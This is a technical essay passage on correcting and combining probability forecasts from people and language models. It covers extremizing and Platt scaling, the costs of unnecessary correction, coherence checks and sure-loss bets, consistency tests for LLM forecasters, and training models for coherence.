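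Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, averaged the forecasts' log odds and then extremized the result. They tested this on forecasts from more than 1,300 experts. Their method has only one number to estimate, so it is hard to overfit to the accidents of past questions. But someone with no past forecasts needs another way to choose that number.

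### Where √3 comes from

A popular choice is √3, or about 1.73, which comes from a theorem. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, consider someone who receives k estimates of a quantity and knows the prior, the best estimate before anyone saw any evidence, but doesn't know how much evidence the experts share. The rule they study is

new estimate = prior + d × (mean estimate − prior).

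If all the experts have the same evidence, the best factor d is 1. If each has a separate piece of equal strength, and the quantity is the sum of the pieces, the best factor is k. Someone who doesn't know which is true has to compromise. Neyman and Roughgarden measure success as the share of the possible improvement over the prior, where 1 is what a person with all the evidence would achieve:

- same evidence: 1 − (d − 1)²
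- separate evidence: 1 − (k − d)²/k².

Setting d = 2k/(k + 1) makes these two results equal, which makes the worse one as good as possible. This value of d is 1.33 for two experts and close to 2 for a large group.

The theorem covers many other ways of dividing up the evidence, as long as evidence from extra experts has diminishing returns. Covering these cases lowers the factor slightly, to 1.29 for two experts and 1.62 for ten, and it approaches √3 as the group grows. With two experts, the rule guarantees at least 76% of the possible improvement, compared with 71% for a plain average.

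So √3 is a safe compromise for someone who doesn't know how much evidence the experts share. It isn't an estimate of how cautious people or models usually are. The theorem is about quantities such as economic growth, and applying the rule directly to probabilities can give impossible answers. For example, with a prior of 20% and a mean of 90%, a factor of 1.73 gives 141%.

Sevilla (2021) avoided this in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* by applying the factor to log odds, which goes beyond what the theorem proves. On 899 resolved Metaculus questions, the mean of log odds had a Brier score of 0.116. Extremizing it by about √3 improved the score to 0.111, the same score as with 1.55, the best multiplier found with hindsight. Moving away from the base rate of 36% instead of 50% improved it to 0.106. Sevilla calculated that base rate from the same questions, so a forecaster at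 the time could only have estimated it, though it seems to have been fairly stable.

Neyman told Sevilla that the factor should ultimately come from data. In a comment on the post, one of the theorem's two authors adds that people should probably extremize less when forecasts are close together, because the forecasters are likely to share more of their evidence. This caution also applies to pooling runs of one language model, since those runs are likely to share much of their evidence.

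### Whether the reasons apply to models

Both reasons for extremizing a human crowd are weaker for repeated runs of one model. If noise were pulling the average toward 50%, the median would do noticeably better than the mean. But for ten runs of the AIA Forecaster, the median and mean scored almost the same.

The runs also share much of their evidence. Ten people with separate evidence would justify a multiplier of 10, but ten runs that share nine tenths of their evidence would justify 0.9 + 10 × 0.1 = 1.9, and only if the remaining tenth is real evidence. If the runs differ only because of random variation in the model's output, the right multiplier is 1.

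Hedging is a different reason to extremize, and it could apply to a single run. Alur and colleagues think that models hedge because of post-training, in which people rate the models' answers, but they don't test this. In one of their two examples, OpenAI's o3, the model behind most of their results, had to forecast whether César Cielo would still hold the world record for the 50-metre freestyle a month later. It estimated that a record this old had more than a 99% chance of surviving any given week, then cut its forecast from 98% to 97% to allow for unknowns. Its own figures imply about 99.4% for the month. A multiplier of √3 would turn 97% into 99.8%, which is closer to that figure.

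The other example is less convincing. o3 was asked whether an index of US corporate bonds would rise over the next month. It found a base rate of about 61%, considered 62% and settled on 60%. The index did rise, but a forecast one point below the base rate is hardly hedging. The correction would raise it to 67%, about six points above the base rate. It would make the same change to any forecast of 60%, whether the forecast should have been 80% or was already right.

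### The AIA experiment

Alur and colleagues tested several corrections on the pooled forecasts for their 498 ForecastBench questions. Without correction, the Brier score was 0.1140.

| Correction | Fixed at √3 | Fitted on the same question set | Fitted on a different question set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling of the mean | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Extremized mean of log odds | 0.1085 | – | – |
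| Isotonic regression | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Straight line | – | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

Isotonic regression fits a series of upward steps to past outcomes, so the fitted curve can take almost any rising shape. For the fits on the same question set, the researchers left out each question in turn and corrected its estimate using the others. What they call Platt scaling with a fixed √3 has no shift, so it only extremizes.

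The fixed multiplier improved the score by 0.0064, compared with 0.0015 for the supervisor, but the two gains may overlap. The complete system, which includes the supervisor, also scored 0.1076, so either the supervisor added nothing to the multiplier's gain or some of the 0.0064 came from the supervisor.

Fitting the correction on a different question set gave little more than half the gain of using √3, even though the fitted version was based on real outcomes and √3 came from a theorem about something else. How well a fitted correction works depends on how closely the old questions match the new ones. The best multiplier for the AIA Forecaster on these 498 questions was 2.27, so √3 (about 1.73) happened to move the estimates in the right direction without going too far.

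Extremizing also improved the superforecasters' pooled forecasts on the same questions, with a best multiplier of 1.72. Since a group of people with separate evidence also benefits from extremizing, the gain doesn't prove that models hedge. However, the AIA Forecaster's best multiplier was larger even though its ten runs probably shared more evidence than the superforecasters did, which suggests hedging. A direct test would compare the best multiplier for a single run with the best for the mean of ten. Hedging would raise both multipliers, but separate evidence would raise only the one for the mean.

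Leakage is another possible explanation, since it can make past forecasts look too cautious. The multiplier that works best on past questions would then be too high for live ones. The questions also shared one forecast date, so many outcomes depended on the same month's markets and weather.

The AIA Forecaster's score of 0.1076 looks better than the superforecasters' 0.1110, but only the AI system's forecasts had been extremized. Alur and colleagues report that the system stayed ahead even when they extremized the superforecasters' forecasts with the multiplier that most improved them. But the original gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15), and extremizing both sets of forecasts makes it smaller.

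### A newer system with little to correct

Murphy tried Platt scaling on the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster and, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, found no overall gain distinguishable from chance. If anything, the test favored Platt scaling, because Murphy corrected each forecast using a formula fitted to the others, which could include forecasts of the same question for other dates.

Preliminary results for another model, Kimi K2.5, were better. Platt scaling raised its score on the ForecastBench index by 0.72 points when the model saw market prices and by 1.48 points when it didn't. Gains of this size would lower a Brier score of 0.10 by about 0.005 and 0.009. The gain was probably smaller with prices because market prices are usually well calibrated, so the forecasts of a model that stays close to them need less correction.

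This may also help explain why Gemini gained nothing while the AIA Forecaster gained a lot. The two systems differ in their models, search tools and prompts as well, so the results don't contradict each other. They show that hedging varies between language models, so the same correction won't suit all of them.

Some apparent hedging comes from a software fault. Murphy's system records a failed run as 50%. If four runs give 95% and one fails, averaging the probabilities gives 86%, and averaging the log odds gives 91%. Extremizing would hide part of this error, but it would also change forecasts where no run had failed. Leaving failed runs out of the average is better.

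### When the fitted correction points inwards

Some models need the opposite correction. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, collected forecasts from seven models on 1,614 Metaculus and Polymarket questions that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026. The models were overconfident, so the fitted corrections pulled their forecasts in. These are the results for Claude Sonnet 4:

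| Method | Brier score | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.146 | 0.104 | 0.723 |
| Platt scaling | 0.129 | 0.034 | 0.723 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.129 | 0.038 | 0.724 |
| Beta-Bernoulli calibrator | 0.125 | 0.027 | 0.742 |

Only 17% of the events happened, so always answering 17% would have scored 0.141, better than the uncorrected model. Much of the benefit of any correction here probably comes from learning that most questions resolve to no. For the same reason, making forecasts less extreme should mean moving them towards a low base rate rather than 50%.

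Platt scaling usually multiplies a forecast's log odds, but the version in this study multiplies the probability itself, which limits how low or high a corrected forecast can go. That matters little when the model is overconfident, but it would be a handicap for a model that hedges.

The last row is the researchers' own method. Their calibrator is a small language model, with one billion parameters, that takes the question and the first model's forecast as input. It outputs a mixture of five beta distributions, which combine into a single curve showing how plausible each probability from 0% to 100% is. The mean of this curve becomes the new forecast, and its spread measures the uncertainty in that forecast.

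The calibrator can't learn the spread from outcomes alone. A beta distribution has two parameters, α and β, and gives the event a probability of α/(α + β). Beta(3, 2) and Beta(30, 20) both give 60%, so they get the same score whatever happens, although the second is much narrower. Dai and colleagues therefore also trained the calibrator to match the spread of human forecasts on each question or, for Polymarket, the spread of prices over time. This improved Claude Sonnet 4's Brier score only from 0.128 to 0.125, but forecasts with a wide spread did have larger errors, whereas the models' stated confidence was a poor guide to error.

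Because the calibrator reads the question, it can raise one forecast of 70% and lower another. This is how it improved the AUC, which Platt scaling can't do. But it needs thousands of resolved questions for training (7,824 here), and it is a second forecaster rather than a simple correction.

The Beta-Bernoulli calibrator also held up better on new kinds of question. When the researchers applied their fitted corrections to 3,208 questions from Kalshi, another prediction market, Platt scaling made Qwen3-32B worse, raising its Brier score from 0.238 to 0.251 and its calibration error from 0.097 to 0.148. Isotonic regression had a similar effect, while the Beta-Bernoulli calibrator lowered the Brier score to 0.228 and the calibration error to 0.059. A likely reason is that more of the Kalshi events happened, so a formula fitted to questions where the answer was mostly no didn't suit them. The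 AIA experiment had a milder version of the same problem when its correction was fitted to different questions.

### The cost of an unnecessary correction

Suppose an assistant is already calibrated, so that events it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Its expected Brier score on these events is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.210. A multiplier of √3 moves the forecast to 81% and worsens the expected score to 0.210 + 0.113² = 0.223. That loss is about twice the AIA Forecaster's average gain of 0.0064, though forecasts near 0%, 50% or 100% would lose less.

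Moving a forecast from p to p′ improves the expected Brier score only if the true probability is past the midpoint between them. Extremizing by √3 moves a 70% forecast to 81%, and the midpoint is 76%. If events given 70% happen 73% of the time, the forecasts are slightly hedged, but extremizing by √3 would make them worse. A multiplier of about 1.2 would move them to the correct 73%.

The Brier score understates the harm near 0% and 100%. If an assistant gives a calibrated 95% chance that a bridge design will pass inspection, the correction turns it into 99.4%. This adds only 0.002 to the expected Brier score, but it cuts the stated risk of failure from one in 20 to about one in 165. Someone who used the corrected estimate to decide how much to spend on a backup plan would spend far too little. The log score is also worth checking before adopting a correction.

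A user can easily correct a forecast twice by mistake, not knowing that the assistant's developer has already extremized it. If the developer moved the forecast from 70% to 81% by multiplying its log odds by √3, doing so again multiplies the original log odds by 3 and gives 93%. That would be right for three people who each said 70% based on independent evidence, but not for one assistant that should have said 81%.

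### Fitting by question type and pulling towards 50%

A single correction can miss errors that cancel out. Suppose an assistant gives a 70% probability to each of its predictions about many court rulings and an equal number of elections, and 80% of the rulings but only 60% of the elections go as predicted. Overall, 70% of the predictions come true, so a single correction would change nothing. Separate corrections would move the forecasts to 80% for rulings and 60% for elections, and improve the Brier score by 0.1² = 0.01.

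Fitting types separately works in practice only if there are enough outcomes of each type. Estimating the two hit rates from 25 outcomes each adds about 0.008 to the expected Brier score, which cancels most of the gain. With 100 outcomes each, it adds only 0.002. Separate fits therefore make sense when each type has at least a hundred or so resolved forecasts and there is reason to expect the errors to differ.

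Murphy's second method is a compromise for smaller samples. It uses the same a and b for every question, plus an offset for each source of questions:

log odds of new forecast = a × log odds of old forecast + b + offset for the source.

The fitting procedure penalizes large offsets, so a source with few outcomes stays close to the shared correction. This procedure raised Kimi K2.5's preliminary gains from 0.72 to 0.98 index points with market prices, and from 1.48 to 1.80 without them. Murphy says the model tended to be overconfident on Polymarket questions and underconfident on questions from DBnomics, a collection of economic and other data. However, an offset moves all of a source's forecasts in the same direction, so it corrects a bias towards yes or no. Correcting overconfidence on one source and underconfidence on another would require a separate multiplier for each source.

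If past forecasts were overconfident, the same formula works with a multiplier below 1. For the overconfident forecaster described earlier, a multiplier of 0.39 turns 90% into 70% and 10% into 30%, which matches how often those events happened and improves the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.21. Baron and colleagues also found groups of people whose best multiplier was below 1, presumably because their forecasts were much too extreme.

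However, pulling towards 50% is a bad idea for rare events. If an assistant gives a 10% chance to an event with a base rate of 5%, a multiplier of 0.39 would raise the forecast to 30%. Pulling towards the base rate would lower the 10% to about 7%. When nobody knows the base rate, a fitted b can partly replace it, as long as the new questions resemble those used to fit b.

Disagreement between forecasts may be another reason to make them less extreme. *Extremizing and Antiextremizing* describes a method of combining forecasts that makes the average less extreme in 18% to 73% of cases, depending on the data. This happens much more often when the forecasts fall on both sides of the base rate. Murphy tried a related rule that moved the pooled forecast from repeated runs further towards 50% the more the runs disagreed. The system tuned the rule's strength on held-out ForecastBench questions and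 set it to zero.

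## Making related estimates agree

Corrections such as Platt scaling must be fitted to resolved questions, and many subjects have too few of them. But some errors can be found before any question resolves. If an assistant's report gives a merger a 70% chance of going through in one place and a 50% chance of failing in another, at least one of the estimates is wrong.

Contradictions of this kind can reveal weak forecasters, or help correct the estimates or judge forecasts that won't resolve for years. Success at one of these uses doesn't imply success at another.

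### Coherence without calibration

A set of estimates is coherent if it obeys the laws of probability. For example, the probabilities that an event will and won't happen must add up to 100%, and a company can't be more likely to go bankrupt this year than to go bankrupt this year or next. Unlike calibration, coherence depends only on the estimates themselves and not on the outcomes.

Coherent estimates can still be badly wrong. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) point out in *Dutch Books for Language Models* that someone who is certain every share price will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

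A forecaster can also be calibrated but incoherent. Suppose a forecaster estimates the chances of success and failure for each project in two groups of equal size, and 70% of the projects in each group succeed. In the first group, it gives success 70% and failure 50%. In the second, it gives success 50% and failure 30%. The events given 70% happen 70% of the time, and the events given 30% happen 30% of the time. Half of the events given 50% are failures in the first group, which happen 30% of the time, and half are successes in the second group, which happen 70% of the time, so together they happen 50% of the time. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but its two estimates for each project add up to 120% in the first group and 80% in the second, when they should add up to 100%.

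### The sure-loss bet

Suppose a forecaster will buy or sell bets at prices that match its probabilities. If it gives the merger a 70% chance of going through and a 50% chance of failing, it will pay $0.70 for a bet that pays $1 if the merger goes through and $0.50 for a bet that pays $1 if it fails. Exactly one of the bets pays out, so the forecaster spends $1.20, receives $1 and loses $0.20 whatever happens. If the two probabilities added up to only 80%, an opponent could buy both bets from the forecaster for $0.80 and make the same $0.20 profit.

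Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) sets out the mathematician Bruno de Finetti's theorem that an opponent can guarantee a profit if and only if the estimates are incoherent. A computer that searches for the best bets will therefore find every contradiction in a set of estimates, including those that appear only when several estimates are combined.

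The size of the guaranteed profit is a measure of incoherence. If the opponent stakes bᵢ on event i, whose stated probability is pᵢ, then

profit = Σ bᵢ × (outcomeᵢ − pᵢ),

where each outcome is 1 or 0 and a negative stake is a bet against the event. The sure loss is the largest profit the opponent can guarantee when the sizes of the stakes add up to at most $1. For the merger, the best stakes are −$0.50 on each event, and the sure loss is 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10.

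Andrews and Sarkar show that the sure loss also measures how far the estimates are from coherence, since at least one estimate has to move by at least that much. In one of their examples, a model gave 40.00% to a share falling by up to one standard deviation and 38.33% to it rising by up to one. These add up to 78.33%, but the model gave 81.67% to the share doing one or the other. Dividing the 3.34-point gap among the three estimates gives a sure loss of about 0.011, so at least one of them has to move by at least 1.1 percentage points.

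An assistant that never bets won't lose any money this way, but its incoherence still costs accuracy.

### Repair by least squares

The least-squares repair replaces a set of estimates with the coherent set that has the smallest total squared difference from it. The merger estimates of 70% and 50% become 60% and 40%. These are the squared errors before and after:

| Estimate | If the merger goes through | If it fails |
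|---|---|---|
| Merger goes through | 0.09 to 0.16 | 0.49 to 0.36 |
| Merger fails | 0.25 to 0.16 | 0.25 to 0.36 |
| Total | 0.34 to 0.32 | 0.74 to 0.72 |

The total falls by 0.02 either way. If the two estimates are plotted as a point on a graph, all the coherent pairs lie on a straight line, and so do the two possible outcomes. The repair moves the point to the line by the shortest route, which meets the line at a right angle. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance to either outcome falls by the squared distance moved, 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. With more estimates and more complicated rules, the reduction is at least the squared distance moved.

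This guarantee covers the set as a whole, so the estimate the reader cares about can still get worse. If the merger goes through, the original 70% was better than the repaired 60%, and the total improves only because the estimate for failure improves by more. Moving from 70% to 60% helps the merger estimate only if the true probability is below 65%.

If a model gives success a 70% chance and failure a 50% chance, averaging can make the estimates agree. This is a form of pooling. The 50% for failure implies 50% for success, and averaging that with the direct estimate of 70% gives 60%. If both estimates are equally reliable and their errors differ, the average will usually be more accurate than either. If the direct estimate was carefully researched and the other was an afterthought, the average will probably be less accurate than the direct estimate. Averaging also cancels a bias towards yes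 that affects both questions equally. For example, a model that gives 55% to an event and 55% to its negation ends up at 50% for each.

With several rival outcomes, the repair takes the same number of points from each. Suppose the forecasts for three job candidates are 70%, 40% and 2%, which add up to 112%. Taking four points from each would leave the third at −2%, so the method sets the third to 0% and the others to 65% and 35%. A forecast of 0% is dangerous because the log score is minus infinity if the third candidate gets the job.

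Dividing each estimate by the total avoids this problem and gives 62.5%, 35.7% and 1.8%, but the guarantee no longer holds. For example, dividing by the total turns estimates of 90% and 30% for two rival outcomes into 75% and 25%. If the first outcome happens, this change raises the total squared error from 0.10 to 0.125.

### Coherence among human forecasters

Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2008) extended the repair to groups in *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts*. Their method finds the single coherent set of probabilities closest to all the experts' estimates, even if some experts skipped questions. Suppose two experts give an event a 70% chance of happening, and a third estimates only the chance that it won't happen, at 50%. The method treats the third answer as 50% for the event and produces an estimate of about 63%. If every expert answers every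 question coherently, the result is the ordinary mean.

In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013) asked people for extra, related probabilities and adjusted each person's answers to make them coherent. They also gave more weight to people whose original answers were closer to coherent. Someone who contradicts themselves probably knows less about the subject or took less care.

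For example, suppose one person gives an event 70% and its negation 30%, and another gives 40% and 90%. The repair changes the second person's answers to 25% and 75%. An equally weighted average for the event is then 47.5%, but giving the first person, whose answers were already coherent, three quarters of the weight raises it to 59%.

In two studies, repair and weighting together improved accuracy by up to 30% compared with a simple average. They also reduced the harm from people who say 50% when they mean "I don't know". Someone who gives 50% to each of three rival outcomes has a total of 150%, so their answers get little weight.

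In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) asked intelligence analysts to estimate the probabilities of rival hypotheses from evidence that also let the researchers calculate the correct answers. Analysts who had been taught Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a standard technique in intelligence work, were slightly less accurate and less coherent than the rest. Adjusting each analyst's estimates to add up to 100%, then averaging across analysts, reduced the average error by 61%.

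The 61% reflects both steps, and much of it probably came from the averaging. The task also suited the repair, because the guarantee applies to the whole set of rival hypotheses and the researchers scored all of them. The guarantee does not apply when someone asks an assistant about a single event.

### Ten checks for language models

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) tested whether language model forecasters that give logically inconsistent answers are also less accurate. They started with 242 questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a program had written from news articles. GPT-4o then wrote related questions, such as the negation of each original, and another model call rejected those that didn't have the right logical relationship. The forecasters answered each question separately, so they could not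 adjust their answers to agree.

The researchers measured incoherence with a version of the sure-loss bet that uses the log score. An opponent who replaces a forecast of p with p′ earns log p′ − log p if the event happens and log(1 − p′) − log(1 − p) if it doesn't. The arbitrage measure is the most that the opponent can be certain of earning from a set of related forecasts. For an event given probability a and its negation given b,

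arbitrage measure = −2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

The researchers set the threshold for failing a check at 0.01, the value of this measure for estimates of 50% and 60%. The merger's estimates of 70% and 50% give 0.043. Estimates of 89% and 1% add up to within ten points of 100%, as 50% and 60% do, but they give 0.057 because they imply probabilities of 89% and 99% for the same event, which are far apart in log odds.

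The table shows the ten checks, how often OpenAI's o1-mini failed them on the platform questions, and how strongly the arbitrage measure correlated with Brier scores across models. A positive correlation means less coherent models tended to be less accurate.

| Check | What must hold | o1-mini failures | Correlation, platform questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | A and not-A add up to 100% | 58% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
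| Paraphrase | Two wordings of A get the same probability | 56% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, B is at least as likely as A | 27% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And | "A and B" is no likelier than A or B alone, and at least A + B − 100% | 24% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | "A or B" is at least as likely as either alone, and at most A + B | 48% | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| And-or | A + B equals "A or B" + "A and B" | 65% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
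| But | "A or B" equals A + "B but not A" | 60% | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | A × "B if A" equals "A and B" | 41% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conditional chain | The same rule for three events | 30% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | A equals its average over B and not-B | 47% | 0.20 | −0.11 |

Checks on conditional probabilities were by far the best guide to accuracy, and the negation check was a poor one. A forecaster that always gives 50% helps to explain why. It passes the negation check, because 50% and 50% add up to 100%. Paleka and colleagues note that it also passes the paraphrase and expected-evidence checks. Of the ten checks, it fails only the "but" check and the two conditional checks. For example, if A has a 50% chance and B has a 50% chance given A, "A and B" should get 25%, but this forecaster gives it 50%.

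A model that hedges on everything can do well on seven of the ten checks without knowing anything. It is therefore not surprising that, on the news questions, those seven correlate less with accuracy than the three it fails.

The correlations are much less certain than they look. The researchers tested eight models, with and without step-by-step reasoning, and left out any forecaster with a Brier score worse than 0.25. Even if all 16 forecasters had qualified and were independent, a measured correlation of 0.60 would be compatible with a true correlation from about 0.15 to 0.85, and a measured −0.36 would be compatible with zero. The 0.92 is also the highest of ten results for the same questions, so it is probably somewhat inflated.

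General ability explains part of the pattern, because better models tend to be both more coherent and more accurate. Across all ten checks, the arbitrage measure had correlations of 0.62 and 0.49 with the Brier score. Error rates on a general-knowledge test had correlations nearly as high, at 0.55 and 0.38. A second measure of incoherence, the number of standard deviations between a set of estimates and a coherent set, correlated more strongly, at 0.85 and 0.66.

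The models in this test are now old, so o1-mini's failure rates are weak evidence about current systems. The difference between easy and demanding checks is more likely to hold for newer models, because it follows from the arithmetic.

### Why more coherent forecasts weren't more accurate

Paleka and colleagues also tried to repair forecasts with a system called ArbitrageForecaster. It writes questions related to the original one, gets a forecast for each from the same model, and finds the coherent set of forecasts that would earn the opponent the largest guaranteed profit. It then returns the forecast for the original question from that set.

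For negation, this amounts to averaging the log odds of the two estimates. For the merger, averaging 70% and 50% this way gives 60.4%, almost the same as the least-squares repair. The system can also repair each forecast in the pair before combining them. The researchers did this up to four levels deep, which takes up to 16 forecasts per answer.

In one experiment with GPT-4o mini, adjusting forecasts to be consistent under negation, paraphrase and expected evidence made the model more coherent on those checks, most of all on negation. It didn't reliably improve coherence on other checks or the Brier score.

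Several things could explain this. The guarantee covers a set of related questions, but the test scored only the original ones. The possible gain is also small. If the estimates for an event and its negation add up to 110%, the least-squares repair improves their average squared error by only 0.0025. The repair also doesn't remove errors that both estimates share. If a model misses an important news story and gives a merger an 80% chance and its failure 20%, the estimates already add up to 100%, so the repair changes nothing.

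When a model can't answer a question, it can also become more coherent by giving less informative forecasts. Changing every forecast to 50% would fix all the negation and paraphrase errors but make a good forecaster much worse.

Adjusting related estimates in pairs can leave them inconsistent. Suppose three wordings of the same question get estimates of 50%, 60% and 70%. If the system averages the first with the second and the second with the third, it returns 55% and 65%, which still disagree. Adjusting all the related estimates together would avoid this.

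### Newer models, asked together and separately

By 2025, leading models rarely contradicted themselves when they saw related questions together. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* tested 21 models and model versions. When exactly one of several outcomes had to happen, every model gave probabilities that added up to about 100% in at least 99.3% of events. The researchers also checked whether models gave a more demanding outcome, such as Bitcoin ending the year above $220,000, a probability no higher than that of a less demanding one, such as Bitcoin ending it above $200,000. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort passed 99.9% of these comparisons, GPT-4o passed 93.0%, and the lowest-scoring model passed 90.1%. The researchers concluded that logical consistency was largely mature.

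At this level, coherence no longer identifies weak forecasters. DeepSeek-R1 scored highest, at 99.6%, on whether the probabilities it gave to the possible outcomes added up to 100%, but its Brier score of 0.303 was the worst in the benchmark, and worse than the score from always answering 50%.

These checks are also easier than those in the 2024 study. The benchmark asks a model to forecast all the outcomes of an event from the same material, so the model can simply make its numbers add up. The checks also leave out conditional probabilities.

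Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, about related events in separate sessions and found that all of them gave incoherent probabilities. Each model saw a share's last 60 daily returns and estimated the probability that the next day's return would fall in one of four ranges, or in some combination of them. The researchers asked 14 of these questions for each of 100 combinations of share and date.

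The average sure loss ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. GPT-OSS-120B's estimates would usually have become coherent with a negligible change of a fraction of a percentage point, while Mistral's would have needed to move by about 20 points. GPT-OSS-120B was released in 2025 and was not one of the newest models, so coherence across separate sessions doesn't simply improve with each generation.

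The more coherent models were also more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between sure loss and Brier score. Part of this correlation follows from the scoring method, because an incoherent set of forecasts always scores worse than the nearest coherent set and the researchers scored all 14 estimates. Leakage may also contribute, because several models' training data extended beyond the test dates, and a model that has memorized the outcomes will be both accurate and coherent. Even so, the ranking suggests that asking related questions separately can identify a weak forecaster.

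The researchers then changed the prompts for GPT-OSS-120B, one feature at a time:

- Asking for all 14 probabilities in one prompt reduced the sure loss almost to zero.
- Asking about an event together with its negation reduced it, while pairing events with a looser logical connection increased it.
- Giving the model the past frequency of each range reduced it, but telling the model to count the frequencies itself and then adjust them increased it a lot. The model probably counted differently in different sessions.
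- Adding an irrelevant remark often increased it, in the worst cases about tenfold. The remarks included that the user's phone battery was at 70%, or that the user felt optimistic.
- Averaging five runs made little difference, because 95% of the answers were identical in all five.

A user should therefore ask for related estimates together to get a coherent report, but separately to test an assistant. A model that has just given a merger a 70% chance of success can subtract this from 100% without thinking about the merger again, so its 30% for failure isn't a separate estimate. The experiment measured only how these prompts affected coherence, so it doesn't show that asking together makes estimates more accurate.

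The simplest repair is to ask about an event and its negation separately, and average the two answers. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* includes a small test of this on 100 events, alongside the average of four differently worded prompts about the event itself. These are the Brier scores:

| Model | One prompt | Event and negation | Four wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.165 | 0.158 | 0.160 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.173 | 0.165 | 0.170 |
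| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.166 | 0.164 | 0.165 |
| Grok 4 | 0.186 | 0.180 | 0.177 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.196 | 0.203 | 0.192 |

Asking both ways improved the score for four of the five models, but every change was smaller than 0.01 and could easily be due to chance. Averaging four wordings helped about as much, so some of the gain may come from averaging in general. Asking both ways also cancels a lean towards yes, which four wordings of the same question would share, and it lowered the calibration error of four models. It takes only one extra prompt, so it's worth trying on questions where the lean could affect a decision.

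### Training for coherence

Training on outcomes with a proper scoring rule should in principle be enough to make a model's estimates coherent, because true probabilities never contradict each other. Some contradictions may still remain in practice, or even grow.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on about 52,000 questions generated from news articles. Most of them asked for a short answer, such as the name of Ukraine's next prime minister, with a probability that the answer was right. The reward depended on the answer and its probability, not on coherence. The researchers then ran the ten checks on questions that resolve by 2028. These are some of the average arbitrage measures, where lower is better:

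| Check | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| And | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| Consequence | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| Paraphrase | 0.030 | 0.020 |
| Conditional | 0.039 | 0.033 |
| Negation | 0.043 | 0.063 |
| All ten checks | 0.031 | 0.026 |

The overall measure of incoherence fell by about 15%. (The main text of the paper gives 44%, which doesn't match its detailed results.) Andrews cites this experiment as evidence that training on outcomes reduces incoherence. That is true of the total, but the average negation error grew, from the equivalent of giving an event 70% and its negation 50% to the equivalent of 74% and 50%.

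The model's forecasts became more accurate over the same training, so its negation errors were a misleading measure of its progress. The errors may have arisen because the model learned to lean towards yes or no. Such a bias adds directly to the negation error without necessarily making the model rate "A and B" as likelier than A. The training also contained only about 2,000 yes-or-no questions, so the model had little practice with the kind of question the checks use.

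Andrews proposes training models directly on coherence. A program would generate a set of related events, ask the model for a probability for each, calculate the sure loss and use it as a penalty. The penalty doesn't depend on how the events turn out, so the program can produce as many examples as needed, including about events decades away. It also covers every contradiction in the set, unlike a list of checks, which covers only the rules somebody thought to include. A second model could look for questions likely to produce contradictions.

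Andrews reports no training experiment for the proposal. A model could also avoid the penalty without making useful forecasts, since giving each of the four ranges of share returns 25%, whatever the company or the date, has a sure loss of zero. Andrews therefore presents the penalty as an addition to other training signals. It can stop a model from giving contradictory estimates, but the model must still be trained on outcomes to learn which coherent set of estimates is right.

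Andrews and Sarkar suggest rewarding groups of answers together, so that a model learns to consider related events even when a user asks about only one. This might work, because in their prompt experiments GPT-OSS-120B could produce coherent estimates when it saw all the questions. But a model might also learn to do better arithmetic on its first guess, which would improve coherence more than accuracy.

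### Estimates that drift predictably

Coherence also applies to estimates made at different times. A forecaster's current estimate should equal the average of the estimates it expects to give later, which mathematicians call the martingale property. Suppose a forecaster gives a drug a 60% chance of approval and expects a trial report tomorrow. If a good report would raise the estimate to 80% and a bad one would lower it to 40%, the forecaster should consider the two reports equally likely.

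He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether a model's starting estimate predicts how the estimate changes as the model reasons. They fitted a straight line:

change in estimate = M × starting estimate + constant.

The slope, M, should be zero. If it is positive, high estimates tend to rise relative to low ones, so the model becomes more committed to its first impression. The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, arguments from an online debate forum and decisions about academic papers. GPT-4o also rated the belief expressed at each step of the models' reasoning.

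With step-by-step reasoning, the slope M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and prompt. On forecasting questions, M averaged 0.037 per step. If it stayed at that value for ten steps, two estimates that began 20 points apart would end up about 29 points apart. Asking the model to think critically reduced M on forecasting questions but didn't bring it to zero. When two copies of a model debated a forecasting question, M was not significantly different from zero for any model or prompt.

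Forecasting set-ups with slopes further from zero also had worse Brier scores, so the extra commitment was mostly unjustified. However, these models were weak forecasters, scoring about the same as always forecasting 50%, and they couldn't search for evidence. The result is reason to be wary of long reasoning without new information, but it doesn't show how a current assistant responds to the evidence it finds.

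The test has a weakness similar to the negation check's. A model that never revises its estimates, however strong the new evidence, passes because its slope is exactly zero.

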